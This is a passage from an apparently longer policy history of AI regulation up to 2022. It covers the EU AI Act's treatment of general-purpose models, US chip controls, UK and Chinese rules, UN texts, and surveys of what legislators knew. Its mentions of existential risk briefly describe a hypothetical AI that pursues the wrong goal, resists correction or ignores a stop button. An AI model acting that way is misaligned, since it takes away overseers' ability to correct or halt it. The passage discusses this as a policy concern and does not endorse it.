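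The start-up is in a very different position. Recruitment was on the high-risk list, and the start-up sells the tool under its own name, so it is the provider. Before the first sale it would have to:

- set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and keep it running for as long as the tool is in use;
- make sure that the data used for training and testing are relevant, representative and free of errors;
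- write technical documentation, which covers any pre-trained system from another firm and the computing resources that went into development;
- build in automatic logs, clear instructions for employers, and a way for a person to oversee and stop the tool;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- carry out its own conformity assessment, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database.

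After that it would have to monitor the tool and report serious incidents. An employer who bought the tool would have lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, watch for problems and keep the logs.

Several of the start-up's duties would be very hard to meet. It did not choose the hundreds of billions of words the model was trained on, it cannot search them for bias, and it may not know how much compute the training took. The model company knows these things but has no binding duty under the proposal to share them. The Commission had noticed the difficulty and wrote in a recital that suppliers of pre-trained models should cooperate with their customers "as appropriate". But recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, create no obligations of their own.

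Other uses of the same service would have fallen entirely outside the proposal. If a customer had asked the model to write phishing messages or explain how to make a poison, criminal law might have applied to the customer, but the AI rules would not have required the model company to test for such abilities before it started selling.

The design was reasonable for most of the AI on sale in 2021. A steelmaker does not have to certify lifts, because the lift manufacturer can test the steel for every property that matters to a lift. The start-up cannot test a language model in that way, because even the developer may not know beforehand what a bigger model will be able to do, as GPT-3's arithmetic had shown.

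### General-purpose AI enters the text

The proposal then went to the European Parliament and to the Council, where ministers of the member states meet. Governments take turns chairing the Council for six months each, and the government in the chair, known as the presidency, writes the compromise drafts.

On 29 November 2021, Slovenia circulated a partial draft that introduced the term "general purpose AI system" for AI that can perform generally applicable functions, such as recognising images, answering questions or translating. Under a new article, putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act, and anyone who gave it a regulated purpose would become the provider. Both points already followed from the Commission's design, but the article made them explicit. In the example, the model company gains an express exemption and the start-up still carries all the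 duties.

France, which held the presidency for the first half of 2022, reversed this. BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, an industry paper from that September, dates the French proposal to 13 May 2022. If a general-purpose system might be put to a high-risk use, alone or as part of another product, its own provider would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity. The model company in the example could avoid these duties by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused", in the wording of the French draft of 15 June.

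The Czech Republic took over the Council presidency in July. On 6 December 2022 ministers agreed on a "general approach", the Council's position for its negotiations with Parliament. They kept the French principle, but the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had adapted them in separate implementing rules. It would have up to 18 months from the Act's entry into force to do so. Subject to protection for trade secrets, providers would also have to give their customers the information they needed to comply. This would have eased the start-up's biggest problem. The exclusion clause remained, and a provider had to use it in good faith and act against any misuse it discovered. Most small and medium-sized firms were exempt from the new articles.

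EU legislators already knew about general-purpose AI when ChatGPT came out. Governments had been negotiating over it for a year, and ministers approved the general approach six days after the release, using articles that officials had drafted beforehand. ChatGPT's popularity may still have surprised legislators in 2023, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

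These articles, however, did not distinguish the most capable models from ordinary ones. Under the Council's definition, a modest speech-recognition program could count as general-purpose AI, just as GPT-3 did. The compute threshold that makes this distinction appeared only in the final Act.

### Who wanted what

The Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the open letter of 2015, was among the earliest groups to press for covering general-purpose AI. It told the Commission in August 2021 that the proposal did not deal properly with systems that have many uses, and published a paper on them in May 2022. Although worry about extinction is a large part of why the institute exists, in Brussels it argued mostly in the law's own terms, about safety, rights and the unfairness of making small European firms responsible for systems they could not inspect. Some academics reached similar conclusions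 for different reasons. Lilian Edwards, a professor of internet law, argued in a 2022 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London that product-safety law fits AI badly because AI services keep changing after sale and involve many parties.

The large developers wanted the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to a high-risk use. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, attributes this position to Microsoft and Google, and uses documents released by the Commission to show that OpenAI's was similar. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the official record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

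OpenAI did so in September, in a seven-page White Paper on the draft law. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote, though it conceded that the model's abilities could serve high-risk uses. It said, for example, that it would not let a customer use GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might allow a tool that suggested text for a job advertisement for a person to review. The start-up in the worked example would probably have broken OpenAI's policy.

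OpenAI's best argument concerned the French clause on misuse. A provider that searched for ways people might abuse its model would acquire "sufficient reasons" to expect abuse and so lose its exemption, while one that never looked would keep it. OpenAI was right that this was a flaw. It proposed that a provider should keep the exemption if it excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed possible misuse and took reasonable steps against it. This would have encouraged providers to look for misuse, but OpenAI's wording did not require an outside body to check a provider's work before the provider claimed the exemption.

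OpenAI also objected to an amendment in a parliamentary committee report of April 2022 that would have classed AI as high-risk if it wrote text a reader could mistake for a human's. The company feared that this would make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E high-risk as a whole, and thought it would be enough to require disclosure that such content was AI-generated. It wanted to be able to update a system to make it safer without a new conformity assessment each time.

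Governments outside the EU lobbied too. In October 2022 the US government sent comments on the Czech revisions. Its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture". But in a passage quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), American officials argued that applying the risk-management duties to all providers of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a supplier may not see what its customers do with a system.

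This is true of a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, but much less true of one that sells access through its own servers, as OpenAI did. OpenAI explained in its paper to the EU that selling access this way let it review who signed up, supervise use by technical means and stop repeated abuse. Such a supplier can see all of the model but only part of how it is used, and its customer the reverse, which is an argument for dividing the duties between them.

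Perrigo quotes Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, as saying of OpenAI's lobbying, "They got what they asked for." She was speaking about the text that Parliament approved in June 2023, which left out the amendment on human-like writing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had sent its comments at the request of policy-makers. The Council gave OpenAI less. In December 2022 ministers kept the misuse clause that OpenAI had objected to, and the principle that providers of general-purpose AI should have duties of their own. They did agree to the delay, which suited the industry and Washington, but the Czech presidency was already rewriting these articles when that autumn's papers arrived, so the papers may have had little influence on the delay.

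OpenAI began its White Paper on the AI Act by stating its mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and repeated its charter's definition of AGI in a footnote. It added that such technology would need oversight "beyond industry alone". Officials in Brussels could therefore read about the company's aim on the first page. The risks OpenAI then discussed were deepfakes, hate speech and unsuitable uses in fields such as hiring.

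### Catastrophic risk in the text of December 2022

The general approach has no article on human extinction, AGI or loss of control, though a few of its provisions could still have mattered in a disaster. It classed AI used as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas and electricity as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems had to report serious incidents, which included a death or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The people overseeing a high-risk system also had to be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. That last rule comes closest in the text to a safeguard against losing control, but it would work only if the system stopped when someone pressed the button.

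Providers of high-risk systems had to analyse the known and foreseeable risks that were most likely to occur, given the system's intended purpose. Concern about existential risk from AI is largely about outcomes that may be improbable and that no provider intends. The expert group's 2018 draft had instead recommended paying attention to some very unlikely events because the harm could be so great.

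Another limit was that the duties began only when a firm put a system on the market or into service, and ministers had excluded research and development. A company could have trained a very capable model and tested it internally for months, as OpenAI was then doing with GPT-4, without having to tell any European authority. If the model had caused harm at that stage, the developer might have broken other laws but probably not this one. The Act also excluded military and national security uses.

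The articles on general-purpose AI offered the best chance to address existential risk. A developer that could not honestly exclude high-risk uses would have needed a risk-management process covering health and safety, and the Commission was to adapt the requirements to such systems. The Commission could have used that power to ask developers whether their systems could help users with weapons or whether human control could fail, though the text did not require it to. Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and final negotiations could not start until it did.

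## Policy in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the United Nations, 2019 to 2022

At the end of 2022, neither the United States nor Britain had a general law on AI, or a bill close to becoming one. American states had passed narrow laws on matters such as insurance and job interviews. China had gone further, with binding rules for two kinds of internet service, and United Nations bodies had issued recommendations. None of these measures required a company to find out whether a model might be dangerous before training it. Existential risk appeared in a handful of official texts and one American statute, but none of them required AI developers to change what they did.

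### What American federal documents were about

Schiff studied what the US government wrote about AI between 2016 and 2020, starting with the 66 documents that the government listed on AI.gov as key to its strategy. He dropped a duplicate and two that hardly discussed AI, leaving 63 documents totalling about 2,300 pages, mostly reports, strategies and requests for information from the executive branch. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs according to the problems, solutions, events and statistics they mentioned. He gave each document equal weight when calculating percentages, so a long report on bias, for example, counted no more than a short report on another topic.

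Schiff examined whether officials treated AI as a matter of growth and national strength, which he calls the traditional approach, or of social and ethical aims. About 96% of the focusing events in the documents were traditional, such as a technical advance or a move by a foreign rival. So were 84% of the indicators, the statistics officials cite to show that a problem exists. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event and only ten mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, although the press had already covered wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition and crashes of self-driving cars.

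These two percentages are weaker evidence about existential risk than they seem, because Schiff counted expert concerns as traditional. A paragraph that cited Hawking's warning would therefore have raised the 96%. His observation that warnings like Hawking's and Musk's were "hardly present" is better evidence. So is an endnote in which he explains that he ranked only problems that averaged more than one mention per document. This excluded AGI, which had fewer than 63 mentions in total, as well as misinformation and monopoly. The sixteen problems he ranked had 4,689 mentions between them, and the most common was the need to realise AI's benefits.

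Ethics came up far more often than AGI, appearing in 57 of the 63 documents, but it was the dominant frame in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation and 4 for geopolitics. Officials often valued ethics as a means to something else, such as gaining the public's trust in AI so that people would adopt it.

Schiff did all the coding himself. He recoded a sample to check his consistency but did not measure agreement with a second coder, and he mostly skipped footnotes and appendices. The government chose the documents, so they show the strategy it wanted to present. They leave out hearings, lobbying and private meetings. Schiff's dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (2022), draws on a wider range of material, including federal policy-makers' social media posts. He again found that attention to ethics was partly superficial and secondary to innovation and international competition. Neither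 work was designed to measure concern about extinction.

Officials may have rarely mentioned existential risk because they had never heard the argument, or because they had heard it and dismissed it. At least one group of government advisers had dismissed it. In January 2017 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported that claims of existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. The panel reached this view because it saw rapid progress on specific tasks but no corresponding progress towards AGI.

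### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created a commission in 2018 to advise it on AI and national security. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its fifteen members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Few official bodies knew the industry so well. Two members, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, had testified at Ted Cruz's hearing in 2016. Another, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and knew the case for existential risk at first hand.

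In its final report of March 2021, more than 700 pages long, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." It recommended raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, making the armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025, and keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also proposed a national pool of computing power for university researchers, who could no longer afford to work at the scale of the big companies.

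The catastrophes the commissioners wrote about were military or biological. They feared that rival powers' automated systems might escalate a crisis before people could intervene, and that AI might help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen. They opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted the US government to state publicly that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They did not ask Congress to address the loss of control over a general AI system.

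Congress followed some of their advice, mostly through the annual law that authorises defence spending. The version that took effect on 1 January 2021 already included the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinated federal research and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement laboratory, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In November 2020, the White House budget office had instructed agencies to avoid steps that would needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth.

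### October 2022: voluntary principles and binding chip controls

On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It contains five principles: systems should be safe and effective, should not discriminate, should respect privacy, should come with notice and an explanation, and should leave people the option of dealing with a person. The Blueprint focuses on automated decisions that affect people's everyday lives. One of its examples is a program, used at hundreds of hospitals, that predicted poorly which patients would develop sepsis.

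Under the Blueprint's first principle, developers should test a system before release and be prepared not to release it. This would have been a serious check on a frontier model, but the Blueprint was not binding and, according to a disclaimer at the front, was not official government policy. It does not discuss AGI or extinction.

Three days later the Commerce Department issued legally binding restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Exporters needed a licence for a chip if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score was the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits.

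Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training large models, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The A100's links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both conditions. A thousand A100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could do the arithmetic used to train GPT-3 in about 29 days.

Whoever wrote the rule understood that large-scale computing depends on the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves, as the condition about links shows. Training a large model means splitting the work among hundreds or thousands of chips that must constantly share results, whereas a chip that runs a finished product on its own has little need to exchange data so fast. The rule still left a gap. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the department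 did not close the gap until October 2023. The threshold also did not correspond to any particular model. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on the older V100, which scores only about 2,000 and remained below the limit.

The department's stated reason was that China could use advanced AI to improve its weapons, speed up its military decisions and monitor its citizens. That September, Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, spoke at a conference organised by a group that Schmidt had set up to continue the commission's work. He said that in such technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". These arguments did not address the risk that AI, whether American or Chinese, might escape human control.

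The chip controls are good evidence that some officials in Washington knew by 2022 that compute was a key input to advanced AI and that a government could control it. They applied this knowledge only abroad. An American company could buy as many A100s as it could afford and train any model without notifying anyone. This was partly because an existing statute let the Commerce Department restrict exports without a new vote in Congress, while no law gave any agency similar power over training models at home.

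### American state laws

State legislatures were more active than Congress, though on a small scale. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) found 32 roll-call votes on state AI bills between 2019 and 2022. They separated consumer protection bills from the rest, which they describe as essentially economic development bills.

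Colorado forbade insurers to use algorithms that discriminate by race, sex and other traits, and Idaho passed a law on algorithms that inform decisions about bail. Illinois required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. Delaware wanted its agencies to plan for workers who might lose their jobs to AI, and New Jersey told its labour commissioner to study AI's effect on economic growth. A bill about catastrophic risk would not have fitted clearly with either the measures on how AI treats individuals or those on the economy.

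Parinandi and colleagues found that US states with rising unemployment or inflation were less likely to pass AI laws, and they suspect that legislators did not want to look inattentive to human workers. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for consumer protection. AI bills at first divided the parties less than other bills did, but slightly more by 2022.

One exception came shortly before this period, when California's legislature formally endorsed the idea that governments and developers should prepare for existential risk from AI. In August 2018 it unanimously adopted a resolution supporting the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 that researchers had drawn up at a Future of Life Institute conference the year before. Under one principle, AI risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". The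 resolution created no duties, and California passed no law on the subject before 2023.

### China regulates recommendations and synthetic media

China wrote binding rules for particular uses of AI before the EU did. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with other ministries, so they did not need a legislative vote.

The first set, on recommendation algorithms, came into force on 1 March 2022. It covers software that selects, ranks or generates content for users, or that assigns work to people such as delivery riders. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations. They may not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices, get minors addicted to a service or spread fake news. They must also promote "mainstream values", which in practice means those of the Communist Party. A provider whose service could influence public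 opinion must register its algorithm with the regulator and undergo a security assessment.

Press coverage probably influenced the clause on delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* reported that delivery apps set deadlines so tight that riders sped through red lights. The story caused public anger and was close to what Kingdon calls a focusing event. The clause requires platforms to improve how their algorithms set working hours and pay. The maximum fine under the rules is 100,000 yuan, roughly $15,000, which is trivial for a large platform, but the regulator can also order a service to suspend publishing new information.

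The second set of rules, which came into force on 10 January 2023, covers "deep synthesis", the use of deep learning and similar methods to produce or alter text, images, sound or video. Providers must check users' real identities, prevent illegal content, keep logs and visibly label material that could mislead the public. Anyone who uses a tool to alter another person's face or voice needs that person's consent. The rules mainly targeted fraud, impersonation and rumours, along with content the state considers a threat to security or its image.

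Officials signed these rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the rules already covered programs that write text or hold a conversation. They also covered companies that only supply a language model to other firms, which would have had no new duties under the Commission's 2021 proposal. In China such a company would count as a "technical supporter" and would have to manage its training data and, if its service could sway public opinion, register its algorithm. China wanted to control what these models produced, so it could impose duties on suppliers of general-purpose models without any particular concern about frontier AI.

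In China, more speculative risks came up only in texts without legal force, not in the regulator's binding rules. A research institute backed by the science ministry and the city government drew up the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019 with leading universities and companies. The principles encouraged continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. A month later, an expert committee under the ministry called for research on the risks of more advanced AI in future. In September 2021 the same committee published ethical norms saying that people should be able to halt an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control. Chinese advisers had stated the basic concern about loss of control more plainly than most Western officials had.

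### Britain's sentence on AGI

Boris Johnson mentioned AI ending humanity before any British strategy did, though as a joke. In September 2019, soon after becoming prime minister, he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race".

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is mostly about skills, investment and economic growth, but it also states that the government takes "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with "the unforeseeable changes that it would mean for the UK and the world". "Non-aligned" means that the system's goals do not match those of humans. Few if any other national strategies of the time were as direct about AGI.

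Earlier in the document, in a passage called "The longer term", ministers recalled AI's long history of missed predictions. But they said concern about AI was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", and linked to "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 article by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell. The government's "first focus" would remain on existing systems. The White House had reached much the same balance in 2016, but it had also said that AGI was at least decades away, whereas British ministers gave no date.

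The strategy included three relevant commitments. Within six months the government would set up "horizon scanning" to improve its awareness of AI safety. The Office for AI, a small policy unit, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks, which would include checking whether the government had enough technical expertise of its own. Officials would also work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. All three commitments were about learning more, which was a sensible place to start and the area where the White House's 2016 plan had been weakest.

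Ten months later the UK Government published a progress report, *National AI Strategy - AI Action Plan* (2022). It lists dozens of measures, from scholarships and visas to a crop map of England that uses AI, but has no entry on AGI, long-term safety or catastrophic risk. Officials may have been working on these subjects out of public view, especially with the security services, but the government had promised to report on how it was carrying out the strategy, including this part.

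On the same day, ministers outlined their plans for regulation in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). They acknowledged that Britain had no law written to regulate AI, only a patchwork of other laws, such as data protection rules on automated decisions. They proposed to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself, and to leave this to existing regulators in fields like medicine and finance, who would apply a common set of principles without legal force. The department mentioned large language models only to ask how to protect people's rights when developers train them on text taken from the web.

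Regulators were to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". AGI did not exist, so on an ordinary reading its dangers were hypothetical and regulators should leave them alone. This need not contradict the strategy, since central government could reasonably watch for distant dangers while regulators dealt with present ones. But this arrangement relied on monitoring that was missing from the progress report. The White Paper that was to settle the policy was due in early 2022 under the strategy, but it had not appeared by the end of the year.

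### The United Nations

In September 2021 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, published *Our Common Agenda*, his proposals for the organisation's next quarter-century. He called for an effort to define and identify the "extreme, catastrophic and existential risks" that humanity faces, and proposed a regular report on global risks, an envoy for future generations and an emergency platform to bring governments together in a major crisis. In a separate passage he suggested a Global Digital Compact, an agreement between states that might, among other things, promote "regulation of artificial intelligence to ensure that this is aligned with shared global values".

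Guterres did not argue that AI might cause extinction. A reader who knew the debate about AGI could easily connect the two passages, since "aligned" is a common term in that debate, but shared values could equally mean privacy and human rights. The proposals also needed the agreement of member states. In September 2022 the General Assembly scheduled a summit for September 2024 to consider them.

The UN's most detailed text on AI came from UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. In November 2021 all 193 UNESCO members adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It opposes social scoring and mass surveillance, and states that as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". China adopted it, but the United States, home of most of the leading laboratories, did not, because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. The recommendation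 is not binding. Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, but had agreed only on eleven non-binding principles.

### An American law on existential risk

Congress put the words "existential risk" into a statute in December 2022. Gary Peters, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Rob Portman, its senior Republican, had introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act that June. It became law as part of the annual defence authorisation, which President Biden signed on 23 December. The package ran to more than 4,000 pages, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members supported this part or knew of it.

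The Act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", which is narrower than the usual definition because it covers only extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The threats to be examined include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies. The list does not name AI, but AI is covered as an emerging technology.

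Peters and Portman's Act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risks over the next thirty years, estimate the likelihood and effects of each, and repeat the exercise every ten years. The agencies must also plan how to keep civilians alive and supplied after a catastrophe. This is an odd remedy for AI, since an emergency plan may help after a pandemic or an asteroid strike but would be of little use if a hostile superintelligence had already taken control. The Act creates no duties for companies that develop AI.

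The department commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation that Matheny, the former member of the security commission, had headed since July 2022. RAND published it in October 2024, with AI as one of six threats. RAND considered AI mainly as something that could make other catastrophes worse, including nuclear war and pandemics, but also listed the disempowerment of humanity among the possible outcomes. It found the uncertainty about AI especially large. Ten years is a long interval between assessments of such a technology, given that OpenAI released GPT-4 and several successors in the 22 months between the law and RAND's report.

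## How much legislators and officials knew by the end of 2022

Official texts are an uncertain guide to what individual politicians understood, because a few specialists can write a passage that hundreds of legislators approve without reading. Finding out would have required asking legislators what they knew, which hardly anyone did before ChatGPT. The direct evidence consists mainly of two surveys of American local officials, an experiment with emails to state legislators, a 2023 poll of British MPs, and remarks by a few members of Congress. None of the researchers tested their respondents' knowledge with factual questions.

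### What American local officials reported

*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) analysed a survey of 690 American local officials from October 2020, five months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Horowitz and Kahn wrote that researchers knew little about the preferences of policy-makers, as opposed to those of the public and AI experts. Most of the survey's questions were about particular uses, such as self-driving cars, autonomous surgery and facial recognition.

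Horowitz and Kahn also scored each official's experience with AI from 0 to 3, based on whether they used AI at home or at work and whether they used services such as Netflix that recommend films or music by algorithm. Officials with higher scores were more favourable to AI in several fields. But watching Netflix could raise an official's score, so the score is weak evidence of whether they had heard of large language models.

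*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring knowledge. The researchers worked with CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls American officials, to survey random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first sample, of 524 officials, answered between 1 April and 29 May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. A separate sample of 504 answered the same questions in May and June 2023.

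Asked whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, 54% of local officials said they would not. In an earlier version of the paper, Hatz and colleagues gave this figure as 52%, with 30% saying they would. These percentages all combine the two years, so none is a result for 2022 alone. The researchers charted the answers by year but did not test statistically whether they had changed. They concluded that the surge of attention to AI in 2023 had not made local officials more confident.

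Because the two samples are almost the same size, the combined figure is close to the average of the two years' figures. If the share who felt inadequately informed had risen or fallen by ten percentage points between the two years, the 2022 figure would still lie between 49% and 59%. So unless opinion moved a great deal in one year, roughly half of local officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI before ChatGPT was released.

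Many local officials had little reason to learn about AI. Of those surveyed, 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 34% thought it likely. An official in a small township was probably right to spend time on roads and drainage instead. Members of Congress had more reason to study AI and more staff to help them. Hatz and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for state and federal policy-makers.

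Some officials who felt inadequately informed still supported regulating AI. Across 2022 and 2023 combined, 64% of officials agreed that government should regulate AI and 54% felt inadequately informed, so at least 18% were in both groups. Support for regulation rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%, and went from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

The researchers did not ask about human extinction, loss of control or the companies that build frontier models. This is a little surprising, since the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker with a strong interest in existential risk, helped pay for the work. The closest questions were about AI's overall effect on the United States up to 2100 and about war between great powers, which 56% of officials expected AI to make more likely between 2025 and 2050.

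The share of officials who expected AI's overall effect over the century to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, according to the earlier version of the paper. But their expectations about any particular effect, such as surveillance, lost jobs or war, did not change by a statistically significant amount. The extinction warnings that reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023 might explain why only overall pessimism measurably rose, but officials had no way to mention them in the questionnaire. The researchers could also have missed modest changes in expectations about particular effects, because each official saw only some of those questions.

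The survey also measured how informed officials felt, not how much they knew. Someone who has read one enthusiastic article may feel more ready to decide than someone who has read ten and learned how much is in dispute. Officials with no interest in AI may have ignored the survey, in which case the true share who felt uninformed was probably higher.

### Emails to state legislators

Daniel Schiff, who had analysed the federal strategy documents, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment to test whether stories attract policy-makers' attention as well as facts do, even on a technical subject (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). In late 2021, with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, reaching nearly every state legislator in the country.

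Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some offices got a story, such as one about the growing rivalry between the United States and China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. Others got neutral information with fact sheets. A control group got only background on the think tank and a link to its website. In each group, some emails emphasised technological competition and others ethics. The legislators were also invited to a webinar that December.

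Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. In relative terms, expert information produced 28% more engagement than the control email, and stories produced 34% more. The researchers concluded that stories worked as well as expert information. They also found that ethics attracted as much engagement as competition, regardless of party.

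It was fairly easy to get state legislators' attention in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and a well-written email was enough to increase it. They were also open to more than one way of looking at AI, whereas federal strategy documents had mostly focused on innovation.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of what legislators knew. A legislator may click on a fact sheet because AI is new to her or because she has followed it for years, and in some offices an assistant probably clicked instead. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests they wanted to catch up, but the researchers did not test what anyone knew before the email or after the webinar. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged more, so the offices with the fewest other sources of information were harder to reach.

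The researchers also did not try a story about AI escaping human control. It might have done as well as the one about Robert Williams, or it might have persuaded legislators that the think tank was not serious.

### What members of Congress said about each other

Members of Congress said openly that their colleagues knew little about AI. Goba (2023) interviewed several of them about eleven weeks after ChatGPT's release for *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, an article on the news site Semafor. Few members could have learned much about AI in that time, so their remarks are reasonable evidence of what Congress knew at the end of 2022.

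Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had a master's degree in artificial intelligence and had founded a video game company, was the member best qualified to judge what his colleagues knew. In March 2023 the *New York Times* paraphrased him as saying that most lawmakers did not even know what AI was. Other members said similar things. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, blamed much of the delay in regulating technology on "technological illiteracy". Don Beyer of Virginia, who at 72 had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning, told Goba, "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT." He thought he was probably a little better informed than the average member.

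Ted Lieu, another California Democrat, had a degree in computer science. In January 2023 he published an essay in the *New York Times* and had ChatGPT write the first paragraph. He wrote that unregulated AI frightened him and that he wanted a federal agency to oversee it, but he thought a commission should first advise Congress on how to set the agency up. He told Goba that members would create the commission "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about".

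Most of these members belonged to the AI Caucus, a group of 32 that existed partly to educate the rest of Congress, so they had some reason to stress how little their colleagues knew. But they worked with those colleagues every week, and admitting that Congress was ignorant did not make them look good.

In his best-known remark, Obernolte told Goba that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to colleagues that the biggest dangers of AI did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes taking over the world". His colleagues had evidently heard of the idea that AI might turn on humanity, at least in its film version. Obernolte was right to dismiss that version, but the serious argument for existential risk requires neither robots nor malice, only a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. A member who concluded from his explanation that the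 whole worry came from films would have understood the argument less well than before. Obernolte may also have discussed the serious argument with colleagues, but he did not mention it in his remark to Goba.

Beyer made a similar point a year later in *Part-time student, full-time congressman. Rep. Don Beyer is learning AI*, an Associated Press story from April 2024 in The Christian Science Monitor. He dismissed robots with red eyes but said there were "deeper existential risks" that needed attention. The examples that follow are mass job losses, biased or inaccurate results, and deepfakes. Politicians and journalists often use "existential" to mean "very serious", so the word alone is poor evidence that a speaker means human extinction.

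### Evidence from Britain and the European Parliament

The nearest British equivalent is a YouGov poll of 108 MPs, conducted in May 2023 for Appraise, an AI policy network that called the poll the first of its kind. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. The small sample gives a margin of error of seven or eight percentage points, and the MPs were again rating their own understanding.

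The poll was also taken half a year too late to measure what MPs knew in 2022. Fewer than one in four felt they understood AI's implications after six months of heavy press coverage, so it is unlikely that many more felt that way before the coverage, though some may have lost confidence as they learned more. The question was about AI's consequences rather than the technology, so an MP could have answered yes while thinking only of jobs and deepfakes.

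Few MPs claimed to understand what AI would do to society, but they had firmer views about institutions. Information Age's *Just 6% of MPs confident in UK regulators to monitor AI* reports that 69% of MPs in the same poll had no confidence in existing regulators to govern AI. It also reports that 45% thought the technology was developing too quickly, while 22% disagreed. The government planned to leave AI to those same regulators, so most MPs doubted the main feature of British AI policy.

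The evidence for the European Parliament comes from members' legislative work. By April 2022, the members in charge of the AI Act had drafted an amendment about software whose text could pass for a human's, so they knew before ChatGPT that such software existed. But most of the Parliament's 705 members left the Act to colleagues on the relevant committees. In 2025, Hatz and colleagues still listed comparisons between American officials and their counterparts in places such as the EU as a task for future research.

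### People in government who did know

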